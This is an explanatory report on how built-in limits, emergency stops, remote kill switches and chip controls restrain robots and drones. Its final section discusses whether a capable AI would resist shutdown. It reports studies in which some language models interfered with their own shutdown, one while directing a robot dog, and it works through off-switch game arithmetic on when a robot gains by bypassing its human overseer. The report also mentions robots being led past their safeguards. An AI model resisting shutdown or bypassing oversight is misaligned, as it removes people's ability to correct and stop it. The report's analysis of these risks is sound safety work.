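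Reducing top speed from 50 to 30 miles an hour would cut a 1.4-kilogram drone's energy on impact from about 350 joules to 126. But the lower limit would hinder users more than recorded flight speeds suggest, because a drone that rarely flies fast may still need its top speed to get home against the wind. A range cap of half a nautical mile would confine the pilot to an area of roughly 2.7 square kilometres around the target, which police could search. Pipeline inspectors and rescue teams would need exemptions from the range cap, and opportunists might then try to get hold of exempt drones.

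Caps are most effective against machines that injure people with their own mass and speed. In December 2016 a man drove a hijacked lorry into a Christmas market in Berlin. German media later reported that automatic braking had stopped the lorry after 70 to 80 metres, which probably saved lives. The driver had killed to get the lorry, but he had not modified it.

A cap can also vary with the surroundings. One established tool, which Perlo and colleagues list among the methods for verifying robot behaviour, is the control barrier function. Engineers define a quantity *h* that is positive when the situation is safe, such as the distance to the nearest person minus one metre. A filter between the planner and the motors then allows only movements that satisfy

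d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

where α sets how cautious the robot is. With α at 1 per second, a robot three metres from a person may approach at up to two metres a second. At one and a half metres it may approach at half a metre a second, and at one metre it has to stop. The filter takes no account of why the planner wants to move, so it works in the same way whether the order came from the owner, an intruder or a faulty AI model. It fails if the sensors miss the person, and it does nothing about a bomb in the robot's basket. A force cap has the same gap, and it also rules out heavy work such as lifting a patient or clearing rubble.

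### Signed software and locked hardware

Software limits offer little protection if anyone can replace the software. Digital signatures address this. The maker computes a short fingerprint of each program and signs it with a secret key. The machine carries a matching public key, which can check a signature but can't create one. When the machine starts, it recomputes the fingerprint and checks it against the signature. If even one character of the program has changed, the check fails and the program won't run. Locked hardware protects the check, for example by keeping the public key in a chip that nobody can rewrite.

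Signing mainly blocks takeovers by outsiders, but it also keeps owners from removing a geofence or a speed cap. It can stop opportunists and many skilled groups, but it doesn't protect a machine whose genuine, signed software contains a mistake. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* reports that security researchers have found serious flaws in commercial robots, including some that could give an outsider control of the machine. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) notes that the firm's researchers had already found nearly 50 vulnerabilities in 2017, when they examined more than a dozen robots from several makers.

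Makers have responded unevenly. Unitree said in September 2025 that it had completed most of the fixes for flaws in its robots and would send them to customers. In May 2026, DJI published an outside audit of two drone models and their controllers and apps. The security company OnDefend spent five months on the audit and reported ten low-risk findings but nothing more serious, according to Security Point Break (2026). OnDefend also found no unauthorised means of remote access. The audit covers only two products, and DJI released it during a dispute with American regulators, but it suggests that a cheap, mass-produced machine can be reasonably secure.

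Recorded Future expects robot makers to neglect security as they compete on price. It advises buyers to keep robots on a separate network, track newly published flaws and plan how they would manage if they had to withdraw a whole fleet. Recorded Future sells security services, so it has an interest in alarming buyers, but following its advice costs little compared with the robots.

Software signing takes away honest owners' freedom to repair and adapt machines they have paid for, and makes them depend on the maker for as long as they use them. It also protects the maker's decisions, whether or not they make anyone safer. Whoever controls the updates can remove a limit as easily as add one. DJI, for example, turned its no-fly zones into warnings through an ordinary update in its app.

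### Authorisation codes

An authorisation code keeps a machine, or one of its dangerous functions, switched off until someone other than the operator approves its use. The best-known precedent is the permissive action link, a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered such locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, where small American detachments guarded some of them on allied bases. A thief or a rebellious officer who seized a weapon could not arm it without the code. Later versions disabled themselves after several wrong attempts.

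The drawback of the locks was that a weapon that waits for a code may not be ready when its owner needs it. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the air force had for years set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros because it worried more about delay than about unauthorised launches. The air force has denied this. If Blair was right, the people the locks were meant to restrain had made them ineffective.

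Activation codes would suit large autonomous weapons, which armies own in small numbers and store under guard. A commander could hold the code for target selection, so that neither a thief nor a single soldier could turn that function on. Codes are also one of the few limits that address an AI acting against everyone's wishes, as long as the AI can't get the code.

Arming codes would work much less well on small drones than on nuclear weapons. Most groups can't build a nuclear weapon, so a stolen one that won't arm is nearly useless to them. But a group that captures a locked drone can buy another for a few hundred dollars, and the captured explosive is just as dangerous without the drone. An army that launches thousands of drones a day would also have to distribute thousands of codes, and tired soldiers would be tempted to use the same code for every drone. Codes can stop a government's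 subordinates and enemies from using its weapons, but the government issues the codes and can use the weapons whenever it likes.

DJI's old unlocking service was a civilian version of the same idea, and its fate shows the main difficulty. The service constantly delayed police and firefighters who had a legitimate reason to fly, while nobody could identify the attacks it had prevented.

### Models trained to refuse

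Geofences and caps apply regardless of what a person is trying to do. A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language can, in principle, judge the request itself. Developers train a model on harmful and harmless requests and reward it for declining the harmful ones. Some also add classifiers that check requests or plans.

Perlo and colleagues report that researchers have got robots controlled by language models to carry out orders that their safeguards should have blocked. Developers have since put more work into physical safety. For example, Google DeepMind's planning model of July 2026 did far better than its predecessor in the test of safety instructions described earlier. But following instructions in a test is easier than coping with a person who is trying to mislead the model.

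Independent tests in 2026 were less encouraging. In the robot-arm trials described earlier, most models usually refused to stab a doll but hardly ever refused orders that risked a fire or similar damage. Unlike stabbing, which looks violent in almost any setting, creating a fire hazard can look like housework. Harm rates on the LEASH benchmark also differed widely between models, so a buyer can't assume that a robot's safeguards are good.

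Better training won't help a model tell a harmful order from a harmless one when the two are identical. "Take this bag to the station entrance" is the same order whether the bag contains sandwiches or a bomb, and a model that can't see inside has no grounds for refusing. Trained refusals therefore work best when the order itself reveals the harm, and worst against hidden payloads. They also offer little protection when the AI itself is at fault, because the model would have to restrain itself.

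Making a model more suspicious also makes it refuse more harmless orders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one order in 100,000 is harmful, and that a model refuses 95% of harmful orders and 1% of harmless ones. In a million orders, it would stop nine or ten harmful ones but also refuse about 10,000 harmless ones, and owners would soon look for a robot that refused less.

How well refusals prevent misuse also depends on where the model runs. If each harmful order had an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A company that runs the model on its own servers could suspend the account after three refusals, which would reduce that chance to about 14%. If the model runs onboard the machine, there may be nobody to notice the attempts.

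### Open models and home-built machines

Most of these limits need a company that installs them and keeps control afterwards. A home-built drone has no such company, so the builder decides whether it has a geofence, a speed cap or a signature check. In the United States the owner can attach a separate Remote ID transmitter, but a builder who plans an attack can leave it off. Roughly a fifth of the registrations with Remote ID list a separate transmitter. DroneXL notes that home-built drones and many racing-style models don't appear in the Remote ID data at all.

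Openly released models cause the same problem for refusals. Anyone who downloads one can keep using an old version after the developer has fixed it, or train it further until its refusals weaken. Perlo and colleagues mention that Physical Intelligence and Unitree have released robotics resources openly. Open release also helps honest researchers, including those who look for safety flaws, so closing such models would make their work harder.

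Defenders of built-in limits reply that most attackers use whatever is easiest to buy. The attacks by Islamic State and the Mexican cartels partly support this, since they used commercial drones. The market is also concentrated enough for one company's decision to matter. DJI made more than 96% of the drones that the follow-on study detected. That figure leaves out drones that don't broadcast, but DroneXL puts the company's share of sales at 76 to 90%.

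But which machines are easiest to buy can change, partly in response to the limits. Suppose that 100 people would attempt an attack, 80 of them with shop-bought machines, and that built-in limits stop half of those 80. If a quarter of the 40 who are stopped then switch successfully to unrestricted machines, the limits still prevent 30 of the 100 attacks. But the 20 who never needed a shop-bought machine are probably the most capable, and if they cause most of the casualties, the death toll falls by much less than 30%. The reply therefore supports putting limits in ordinary products, but gives little reason to expect them to prevent the worst attacks.

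It also assumes that ordinary products have the limits. Since 2025 the best-selling drones have only warned pilots who approach an airport.

| Limit | What it blocks best | Whom it stops | Who gets past it | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geofence | Payload attacks and ramming at listed places | Careless users, some opportunists | Skilled groups, states | Delays, errors in the map |
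| Remote ID | Nothing directly; helps trace the person behind a payload attack | Careless users, opportunists who fear arrest | Skilled groups, states | Less privacy for pilots |
| Caps on speed, force and range | Ramming; payload attacks from far away | Careless users, opportunists | Skilled groups, states | Less lifting power, reach and reserve in wind |
| Signed software, locked hardware | Takeovers; removal of other limits | Opportunists, many skilled groups | States, and groups that find a flaw in the signed software | Harder repairs, dependence on the maker |
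| Authorisation codes | Unauthorised use of purpose-built weapons; AI that acts by itself | Thieves, rebellious soldiers, some skilled groups | The state that holds the codes | Delay, loss of readiness |
| Trained refusals | Openly harmful orders from owners or intruders | Careless users, many opportunists | Skilled groups, states | Refusals of harmless orders |

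## How does an operator or maker stop a machine that moves?

If a machine's built-in limits fail, or it never had any, somebody has to stop it while it is moving. Factories have long relied on a red emergency button, but engineers developed it mainly for machines that stay in one place. A machine that flies, balances or drives in traffic can become more dangerous if it loses power.

### Three ways to stop a machine

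The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three stop categories, which Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the motors immediately.
- Category 1 keeps the power on until the machine has stopped, then cuts it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

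The American standard NFPA 79 uses the same categories, according to Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations*.

Under the 2006 edition of ISO 13850, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, according to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*. The stop must stay in force until a person resets it where it was triggered, and the reset alone must not restart the machine. Category 2 is unsuitable because it leaves the motors powered, so a software fault could set them moving again.

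A category 0 stop is usually safe for a robot arm in a car factory because brakes lock its joints and its base is bolted to the floor. A drone that loses power in flight falls. A 1.4-kilogram drone that drops 30 metres hits the ground with up to about 410 joules of energy, more than the 350 joules it has when flying at 50 miles an hour. A car without engine power keeps rolling until something slows it. A moving vehicle therefore needs something like a category 1 stop, and a drone needs enough power to land.

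Even in a factory, the emergency stop is only a backup. The Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* calls it a "complementary protective measure", because it does nothing until a person notices the danger and reaches the button. Reaching the button is harder when it is on a machine that is moving away. In Anthropic's robot-dog experiment, an organiser had to grab the robot to switch it off, which would have been dangerous if the robot had weighed 80 kilograms or carried a weapon.

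A wireless stop button works from a distance but depends on a radio link. The American company Agility Robotics writes in *Built for the Real World* that, up to the third generation of its humanoid Digit, a remote emergency stop was the robot's only functional safety feature. A button also can't make a payload safe, so stopping a robot that is carrying a bomb leaves the bomb wherever the robot stopped.

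### Humanoids that need power to stand

A humanoid has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright, much as a standing person does. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) presents the findings of a study group at IEEE, the engineering association. It concludes that braking every joint of a humanoid and cutting the power doesn't necessarily make it safe, because the locked pose may be unstable. Most robot safety standards assume a fixed base or one that stays upright without power, so they don't cover humanoids.

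The average humanoid model in the data is 163 centimetres tall and weighs 66 kilograms. If its centre of mass drops by 80 centimetres in a fall, it releases about 520 joules, seven times its kinetic energy when walking at 1.5 metres a second. Pressing the stop button could therefore turn a small danger into a larger one for a child standing next to the robot. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reports that some models now approach 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms). Makers told the newspaper that they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid. This is reassuring, but it is weak evidence of safety in crowded places, where few humanoids work yet.

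Prather and Keller discuss a protective zone around the robot as one possible solution. If someone enters the zone, the robot puts both feet on the ground and becomes almost motionless, ideally in a pose from which it would fall away from the person. The zone's radius might equal the robot's height, adjusted for its movement. For the average humanoid, the zone would cover more than eight square metres and be wider than most corridors. The study group offers this as an illustration rather than a recommendation. A robot that stopped moving whenever someone passed would get little work done in a hospital.

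Engineers also can't easily prove that such a stop works. For ordinary safety equipment, they estimate how often a component will fail per hour. But a humanoid's balance depends much more on what it is doing, and it can fall even when every component works, for instance if someone bumps into it while it is lifting a box on a wet floor. Prather and Keller found no standard test for checking balance as a safety function. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, has since published a test standard for legged robots on stairs, slopes and obstacles, but it measures how well they move rather than how safely they stop.

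ISO is also writing ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for machines that could fall over without power. It approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). By June 2026 the standard had reached the committee-draft stage, when national standards bodies comment on the text. The experts aim to publish it around May 2028.

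The draft leaves out many of the machines that raise concerns about misuse. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* limits the draft to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and excludes flying robots, road vehicles and robots steered entirely by remote control. The draft covers misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, but safety engineers usually take this to mean carelessness, such as overloading a robot, rather than an attack. Humanoids in homes come under ISO 13482, a separate standard for service robots. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* lists a revised version in its final approval phase.

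Companies haven't waited for the standard to add safety features. Digit has a category 1 stop, which keeps its motors powered until it can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, reports that the newer Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, detects people and moves aside, stands still or sits down. Sitting is sensible because the robot has less far to fall if its power goes off.

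The German company Neura makes a humanoid that weighs about 80 kilograms. The company's founder told Mint that the robot will collapse onto itself, like a building in a controlled demolition, if it can't recover its balance. Other makers put arms on a heavy wheeled base, which can't climb stairs but allows a much simpler emergency stop. These are all the companies' own descriptions, and a promotional video of a robot sitting down doesn't show how often it would do so in time.

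### What a machine does when it loses contact

A radio stop button fails if its signal doesn't reach the machine. Engineers avoid this problem by designing the machine to run only while it receives a regular signal, called a heartbeat. The operator stops the machine by turning the heartbeat off. The machine also stops if the transmitter breaks, the controller's battery dies or a thick concrete wall blocks the signal.

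The machine needs a timeout, which is how long it waits for the next heartbeat before it reacts, and it keeps moving during that time. At 20 kilometres an hour, a robot with a two-second timeout travels 11 metres before it starts to brake. If it then slows by three metres a second every second, it needs another five metres to stop. A drone flying at 15 metres a second with a ten-second timeout travels 150 metres, which could take it across a road and into a school playground.

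A shorter timeout reduces that distance but causes more false stops. Suppose a transmitter sends a heartbeat every half second and each one has a 10% chance of getting lost, independently of the others. A two-second timeout expires after four losses in a row:

| Timeout | Consecutive losses needed | False stops | Distance covered at 20 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2 | About 65 an hour | 5.6 m |
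| 2 seconds | 4 | About 2 every three hours | 11 m |
| 4 seconds | 8 | About 1 in 15,000 hours | 22 m |

In this example, a four-second timeout looks like an excellent choice for a robot in an empty warehouse. Elsewhere, a lift or a tunnel can block every signal for a minute, which is longer than a timeout of a few seconds allows. The engineers have to improve the radio coverage or accept that the robot will stop there.

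The machine's behaviour after the timeout matters as much as the length of the timeout, and it has to suit where the machine is and what it is doing. A delivery robot can usually stand still, but not on a level crossing. A drone can hover, land where it is or fly back to its starting point. However, hovering only postpones the decision until the battery runs low, landing may put the drone on a motorway, and flying back requires working navigation and a clear route. A car should pull over rather than stop in a tunnel. If a humanoid is carrying a pan of boiling water, the best response might be to put the pan down first.

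Heartbeats are useful against an intruder who has taken over a machine if he can't forge the signal. Each heartbeat therefore needs a digital signature and a number that is never reused, so that replaying an old one doesn't work. A separate circuit should check the signature and control the power to the motors. The stop then doesn't depend on the cooperation of the AI directing the machine, as long as the AI can't alter that circuit or obtain the signing key.

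A heartbeat signal won't stop an owner who wants to hurt people, because he will keep sending it. The maker could send it instead, but then every machine would depend on the maker's servers, and a rescue robot might stop if it lost reception in a collapsed building.

Armies also dislike lost-link failsafes because an enemy can use a jammer to defeat a drone that stops or turns back whenever it loses contact. A drone with terminal guidance instead carries on with the attack its pilot began. Whatever the timeout setting, a drone that continues without its link cannot be relied on to obey a late order to stop, for example when a civilian car drives up beside the target.

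### How reliable can a stop be?

Rocket and missile ranges have much stricter rules than robot makers. A flight termination system ends the flight of a vehicle that threatens to leave its permitted area. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), which American test ranges use, describes it as part of a larger safety system that also tracks the vehicle and receives data on its condition. The FAA accepts both destructive ways of ending a flight and non-destructive ones, such as cutting an engine's thrust so that the vehicle can land.

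The range's safety staff control the termination system and hold the keys to the control consoles. The team flying the vehicle, which wants the test to succeed, can't activate the system without the safety staff's approval. This separation is probably the easiest part for other operators to copy. A safety officer with no share in the profits has much less reason to delay stopping robots than a company that loses money every minute they stand still.

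For rocket launches, the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required an analysis to show that each system had a predicted reliability of 0.999 at the 95% confidence level. This means the system should fail no more than once in 1,000 uses, with only a 5% chance that the evidence would look this good if the system were worse. To demonstrate that by testing alone, engineers would need 2,995 trials without a failure, the smallest *n* for which 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05. If one trial failed, they would need about 4,740 in total. Engineers can't launch that many rockets to test a safety device, so they combine tests of individual parts with a mathematical model of the whole system. They also look for single failures that would disable it.

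At 500 dollars per drone, 2,995 destructive trials would destroy about 1.5 million dollars' worth of drones. A large manufacturer could afford that once, but not after every software update. It is better to keep the stop separate from the rest of the software, so that an update to the navigation program doesn't change it. Even then, if someone had to stop a fleet of 10,000 machines, a reliability of 0.999 would leave about ten running. American rules now also allow less reliable systems in some circumstances. The Federal Register (2025) distinguishes "highly reliable" flight safety systems from "reduced reliability" ones.

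The rules on land mines are a precedent for limiting weapons that nobody can call back. The mines protocol of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty under which states also discuss autonomous weapons, was amended in 1996. It requires anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves, and at most 10% may fail to do so within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that disables it, such as a battery that runs out permanently, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

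If a state scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may therefore remain after 30 days, but no more than ten may still work after 120. A backup that fails in 1% of mines is good enough to meet the second limit. If self-destruction fails in 10% of mines and the backup fails independently, both fail in only 0.1%. Two less reliable devices that fail for different reasons can therefore match one very reliable device, and they are often cheaper. A robot could likewise have a timer that switches it off and a separate part that stops working after a fixed period.

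But 30 days is far too long for a machine that can move. A mine endangers the field where it lands, while an armed robot could reach a village within an hour. Even after its battery dies, a drone still carries its explosive, and a child may find it.

Both sets of rules deal with accidental failure. An engineer who calculates a reliability of 0.999 assumes that nobody has deliberately disconnected the system. Safety staff at a launch range inspect the system before the flight, but nobody inspects a household robot every morning.

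### Switching off at a distance

The company behind a cloud-run machine can stop directing it without physical access to it. OpenAI did something similar in January 2025, when it closed the account of a developer who had connected one of its models to a motorised rifle mount. Videos online showed the mount aiming and firing in response to spoken instructions. OpenAI said that, before journalists asked about the project, it had identified a violation of its rules against using its services to develop weapons and had told the developer to stop.

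Closing the account took away the part of the system that understood speech. The company could do this without access to the rifle or the motors, and without knowing where the developer lived. The developer still had both, though, and he could look for another model, including one that runs on a computer at home. These videos had spread widely, so it is unclear how often a company would notice someone who kept a similar project private.

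Closing a customer's cloud account does not necessarily stop a moving machine. A humanoid that loses its cloud planner switches to its lost-link behaviour, which is what it is programmed to do when the connection drops, and that may be to finish its current task. A cloud company that wants a reliable stop therefore has to agree on that behaviour with the robot's maker before it sells the service.

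If the model runs on the machine itself, closing an account won't stop it. The maker can build in a command that disables the machine, but the machine has to be online to receive it. If a maker sends the command to 10,000 robots and 90% connect within a day, the other 1,000 keep working. Those may include the most dangerous ones, because someone planning an attack has a reason to keep their robot offline.

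Remote disabling works better against thieves who don't expect it. In 2022 Russian soldiers reportedly took farm machinery worth about five million dollars from a dealer in Melitopol, in occupied Ukraine. Some of it ended up in Chechnya, more than 1,000 kilometres away, where the new holders couldn't drive the combine harvesters because someone had locked them remotely. They could still sell the machines for parts.

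A maker could also stop offline machines by making them require a new licence periodically, which works like a heartbeat with a very long timeout. If licences last 30 days and their expiry dates are evenly spread, an offline robot will run for another 15 days on average after the maker stops renewing them. That would limit how long a stolen fleet stays useful, but it would be much too slow to prevent an attack planned for the next day. It would also stop an honest farmer's robot after a month without reception, and every robot would stop for good if the maker went bankrupt and nobody took over its servers.

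### Switches inside chips

Some researchers and legislators want to put such controls in the chips that run AI models, where they are harder to remove than in ordinary software. In 2024, researchers at the Center for a New American Security proposed chips that could help verify their own location or would need a licence to keep working. The Chip Security Act, an American bill introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have some form of location verification before export. It is mainly meant to catch smugglers who take AI chips to China.

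A trusted server can estimate how far away a chip is by sending it a request that only that chip can answer and timing the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. The real limit is shorter because signals travel more slowly through cables and the chip needs time to compute its reply. This method can show that a chip isn't on another continent, but it can't identify the warehouse the chip is in.

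Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, objects strongly to switches that others control. David Reber, its chief security officer, argued in August 2025 that a hardware kill switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He compared it with the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip from the 1990s that gave the government a way to read messages and turned out to have security flaws. He accepted features like remotely wiping a lost phone, because the owner chooses to turn them on.

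Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object. Days before Reber's article, Chinese regulators had summoned the company over suspected backdoors in a chip it sold to China, and few foreign customers would want a chip that Washington could turn off. But that motive doesn't make the security argument wrong. A hardware flaw may last as long as the chip, whereas software flaws can often be fixed with an update. One stolen key could also affect hospitals and laboratories in many countries at once.

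The argument is much weaker against checking a chip's location, because someone who broke into that system would learn roughly where chips are but couldn't switch them off. Nvidia itself developed software to do this later in 2025, but customers decide whether to install it, so it will mostly locate chips whose owners have no reason to hide them.

These proposals would affect robots and drones mainly through the data centres that run or train large models. The small Nvidia computers that investigators found in Russian drones are far less powerful than the chips that worry Congress, and a drone without an antenna couldn't respond to a location check. A licence requirement could still disable a stolen stock of such computers after some months. To cover drones, however, governments would have to control cheap computers that schools, factories and hobbyists also use, which would burden very many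 people for a small gain.

### When the whole fleet stops

A stopped machine can block the way for others, even though stopping is often described as the safe choice. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and held up traffic, and the company suspended its service. Driverless taxis in Wuhan also reportedly stopped in traffic in 2026.

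Waymo said its cars normally treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a remote employee to confirm that they may go. The blackout produced far more of these requests than usual, and the answers came too slowly. The cars still handled most dark junctions, crossing more than 7,000 that day, but the confirmation safeguard depended on people having time to respond.

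In a hypothetical fleet, 20 employees each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. That is more than enough for an ordinary day with ten requests a minute. But if 100 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute, and after ten minutes 600 are waiting. Fleet operators therefore have to plan for the day when all their machines need help at once, which is also when ambulances most need clear roads.

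Someone could cause such a stoppage deliberately. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for Oslo, tested a Chinese-made Yutong bus and a Dutch VDL bus to find out what outsiders could do to them. It found that Yutong had remote access to its bus for software updates and diagnostics, including to the system that controls the battery and power supply. In theory, the manufacturer could use that access to stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus couldn't receive software updates over the air.

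The test didn't show that Yutong had ever stopped a bus or planned to, and Ruter said that nobody could steer one remotely. Yutong said that it complies with the laws of the countries where its vehicles operate. Any maker, Chinese or not, that can replace the power-control software in a vehicle can probably also disable it. A city that buys buses with remote updates is therefore probably buying buses that the maker can disable remotely, even if the contract doesn't mention it.

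Anyone who takes over that switch can stop the whole fleet. Suppose an intruder has a 1% chance each year of obtaining the key that stops 10,000 vehicles. The expected number of malicious stops is 100 a year, but unlike ordinary breakdowns, they would not be spread out over time. On average, 99 years out of 100 would have none, and in the other year all 10,000 vehicles could stop within the same minute, some of them on bridges or in front of fire stations.

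Makers can reduce this danger by letting the emergency channel stop a vehicle but not steer it or change its software. An intruder could then cause a traffic jam but couldn't drive buses into people. Makers can also require two employees, each with their own key, to approve any stop that affects more than a few vehicles. If an intruder had an independent 1% chance of obtaining each key, his chance of obtaining both would be 0.01%. The actual gain would be smaller, because an intruder who breaks into the company's network may find both keys there.

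If the fleet is divided into groups with separate keys, a thief who steals one key can stop only one group. All of these precautions also slow a legitimate stop. If an intruder has taken control of 10,000 cars and is driving them into crowds, the company needs to halt the whole fleet within seconds, and it may not have time to find a second employee or use 50 separate keys. A reasonable compromise is to let one person stop a single vehicle or a small group immediately, but require two people to stop the whole fleet and always have two on duty.

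## Would a capable AI accept being switched off?

The stops described so far can fail by accident or because an intruder disables them. A capable AI could also work against the person trying to stop it. Researchers have argued about this possibility for almost two decades. They use words such as "goal" and "prefer" to describe how a system chooses between actions, without implying that it has feelings.

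### Why a machine with a goal might avoid shutdown

Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 gave the best-known versions of the argument. It needs four premises:

1. The AI chooses actions by how much they advance some goal.
2. For almost any goal, the AI will achieve more if it keeps running than if somebody switches it off.
3. The AI can predict that somebody might switch it off, and it can do something to prevent this.
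4. Nothing else that guides the AI's choices outweighs what it would gain by preventing shutdown.

If all four are true, the AI will resist being switched off, even if it has no survival instinct. Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it has been switched off.

The second premise is the easiest to defend, because a robot can't deliver parcels, guard a warehouse or search for survivors without power. Alexander Turner and colleagues expressed the idea mathematically in 2021. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains it with a small virtual world, in which an agent's first move takes it into one of two rooms or into permanent shutdown. The agent has further choices in either room but none after shutdown, so a room is the better first move for most goals. If an agent could end up in any of ten places, including shutdown, and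 a random goal were equally likely to favour each, shutdown would be best for one goal in ten. But this result applies to agents that pursue their goals optimally, and developers don't choose a robot's goals at random.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the machine as well as the model. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing AI that doesn't know people can switch it off and couldn't stop them if it did. A robot with a wired stop that its software can't override is in a similar position, whatever its model prefers.

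Trained models cast more doubt on the first and fourth premises. Developers train a language model on text and examples and reward the answers they like, rather than writing a goal into it. The result may be closer to a collection of habits than to a system that maximises anything. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) adds that even an AI with goals may have several, including respect for what people want, so staying on could serve one goal but undermine another.

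Suppose a delivery robot assigns +1 to each parcel it delivers and −50 to disobeying a stop order. It would obey the order if it had 30 parcels left to deliver, but not if it expected to deliver another 5,000 over the coming years. Whether the fourth premise holds therefore depends on how strongly the AI values obedience relative to everything else, which developers can't easily determine from a trained model.

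*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, argues that training often leaves agents with a reason to avoid shutdown. Many reward functions, which are rules for scoring outcomes, can fit an agent's training equally well but score new situations differently. Suppose one of them makes shutdown the best choice in a new situation. Swapping its score for shutdown with its score for a state the agent can keep returning to creates another function that fits the training just as well. This new function makes shutdown a bad choice if the agent gives enough weight to the future. If there are nine such states, nine of these altered functions exist for every function that favours shutdown.

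This makes resistance likely only if training is equally likely to produce any of these functions, which Thorstad finds implausible. Someone who has learned not to steal won't take an unattended albino snake just because the situation is new. He is right that trained models also apply what they have learned to unfamiliar cases, though robots may do so less well. In the safety tests described earlier, models were worse at judging danger from video than from text, so a robot that obeys typed orders might not obey a shout or a raised hand as reliably.

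Thorstad mainly asks whether people could stop an AI that was about to cause an existential catastrophe, and he finds little evidence that an AI would resist. A much smaller failure would matter in a mobile machine. A 90-kilogram robot that keeps working until its task is finished, despite being told to stop, can injure someone even if it has no plan to keep itself running.

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) found that some language models interfered with their own shutdown in tests. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports a demonstration in which a model did so while directing a robot dog. Researchers at Google DeepMind blame unclear instructions, because clearer ones eliminated the behaviour in the three models they tested. However, Schlatter and colleagues found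 that some models still interfered after being explicitly told not to.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) examines when a robot would leave its off switch alone. The robot aims to do whatever is best for a particular human, but it doesn't know how good the action it is considering would be for her. It has three options. It can act at once and bypass her, for instance by disabling the switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer to her by telling her the plan and waiting for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

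Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the human always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

If she makes the wrong choice at a rate *e*, she sometimes blocks a good action and sometimes allows a bad one:

value of deferring = 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

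Deferring beats acting when 6 − 10*e* is more than 2, so *e* has to be below 0.4. If the robot is more confident that the action is good, the human has to be more reliable:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Deferring is better if *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 − 10*e* | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 − 10*e* | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 − 10*e* | 0.05 |
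| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10*e* | 0.01 |

In each row, the robot should defer if the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. At 0.6, a human who decides by tossing a coin is wrong half the time, so deferring is worth only 1. Her decision contains no information, so it gives the robot no reason to defer.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general version. If the human never errs, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They also study a human who errs mainly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

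Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here E[π′] measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as its value rises, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the quality of her judgement. The second term is the value that would be lost if her corrections were random.

### Overconfident machines

The robot bases these calculations on its own estimate, which may be wrong. Suppose the true probability that the action is good is 0.6, but the robot puts it at 0.95, and the human errs 10% of the time. The robot calculates a value of 9 for acting and 8.5 for deferring, so it bypasses her. The true values are 2 for acting and 5 for deferring, so the robot's overconfidence loses an average of 3 per decision and removes her chance to correct the mistake.

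Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, so making it doubt everything is no solution. They also show that excessive doubt reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. Their game leaves out the time it takes to ask. If waiting lowers the payoff by 0.5 and the action has a 0.95 probability of being good, deferring can at best equal acting, even with a perfect human. A drone with two seconds to avoid a cyclist would often gain nothing by deferring.

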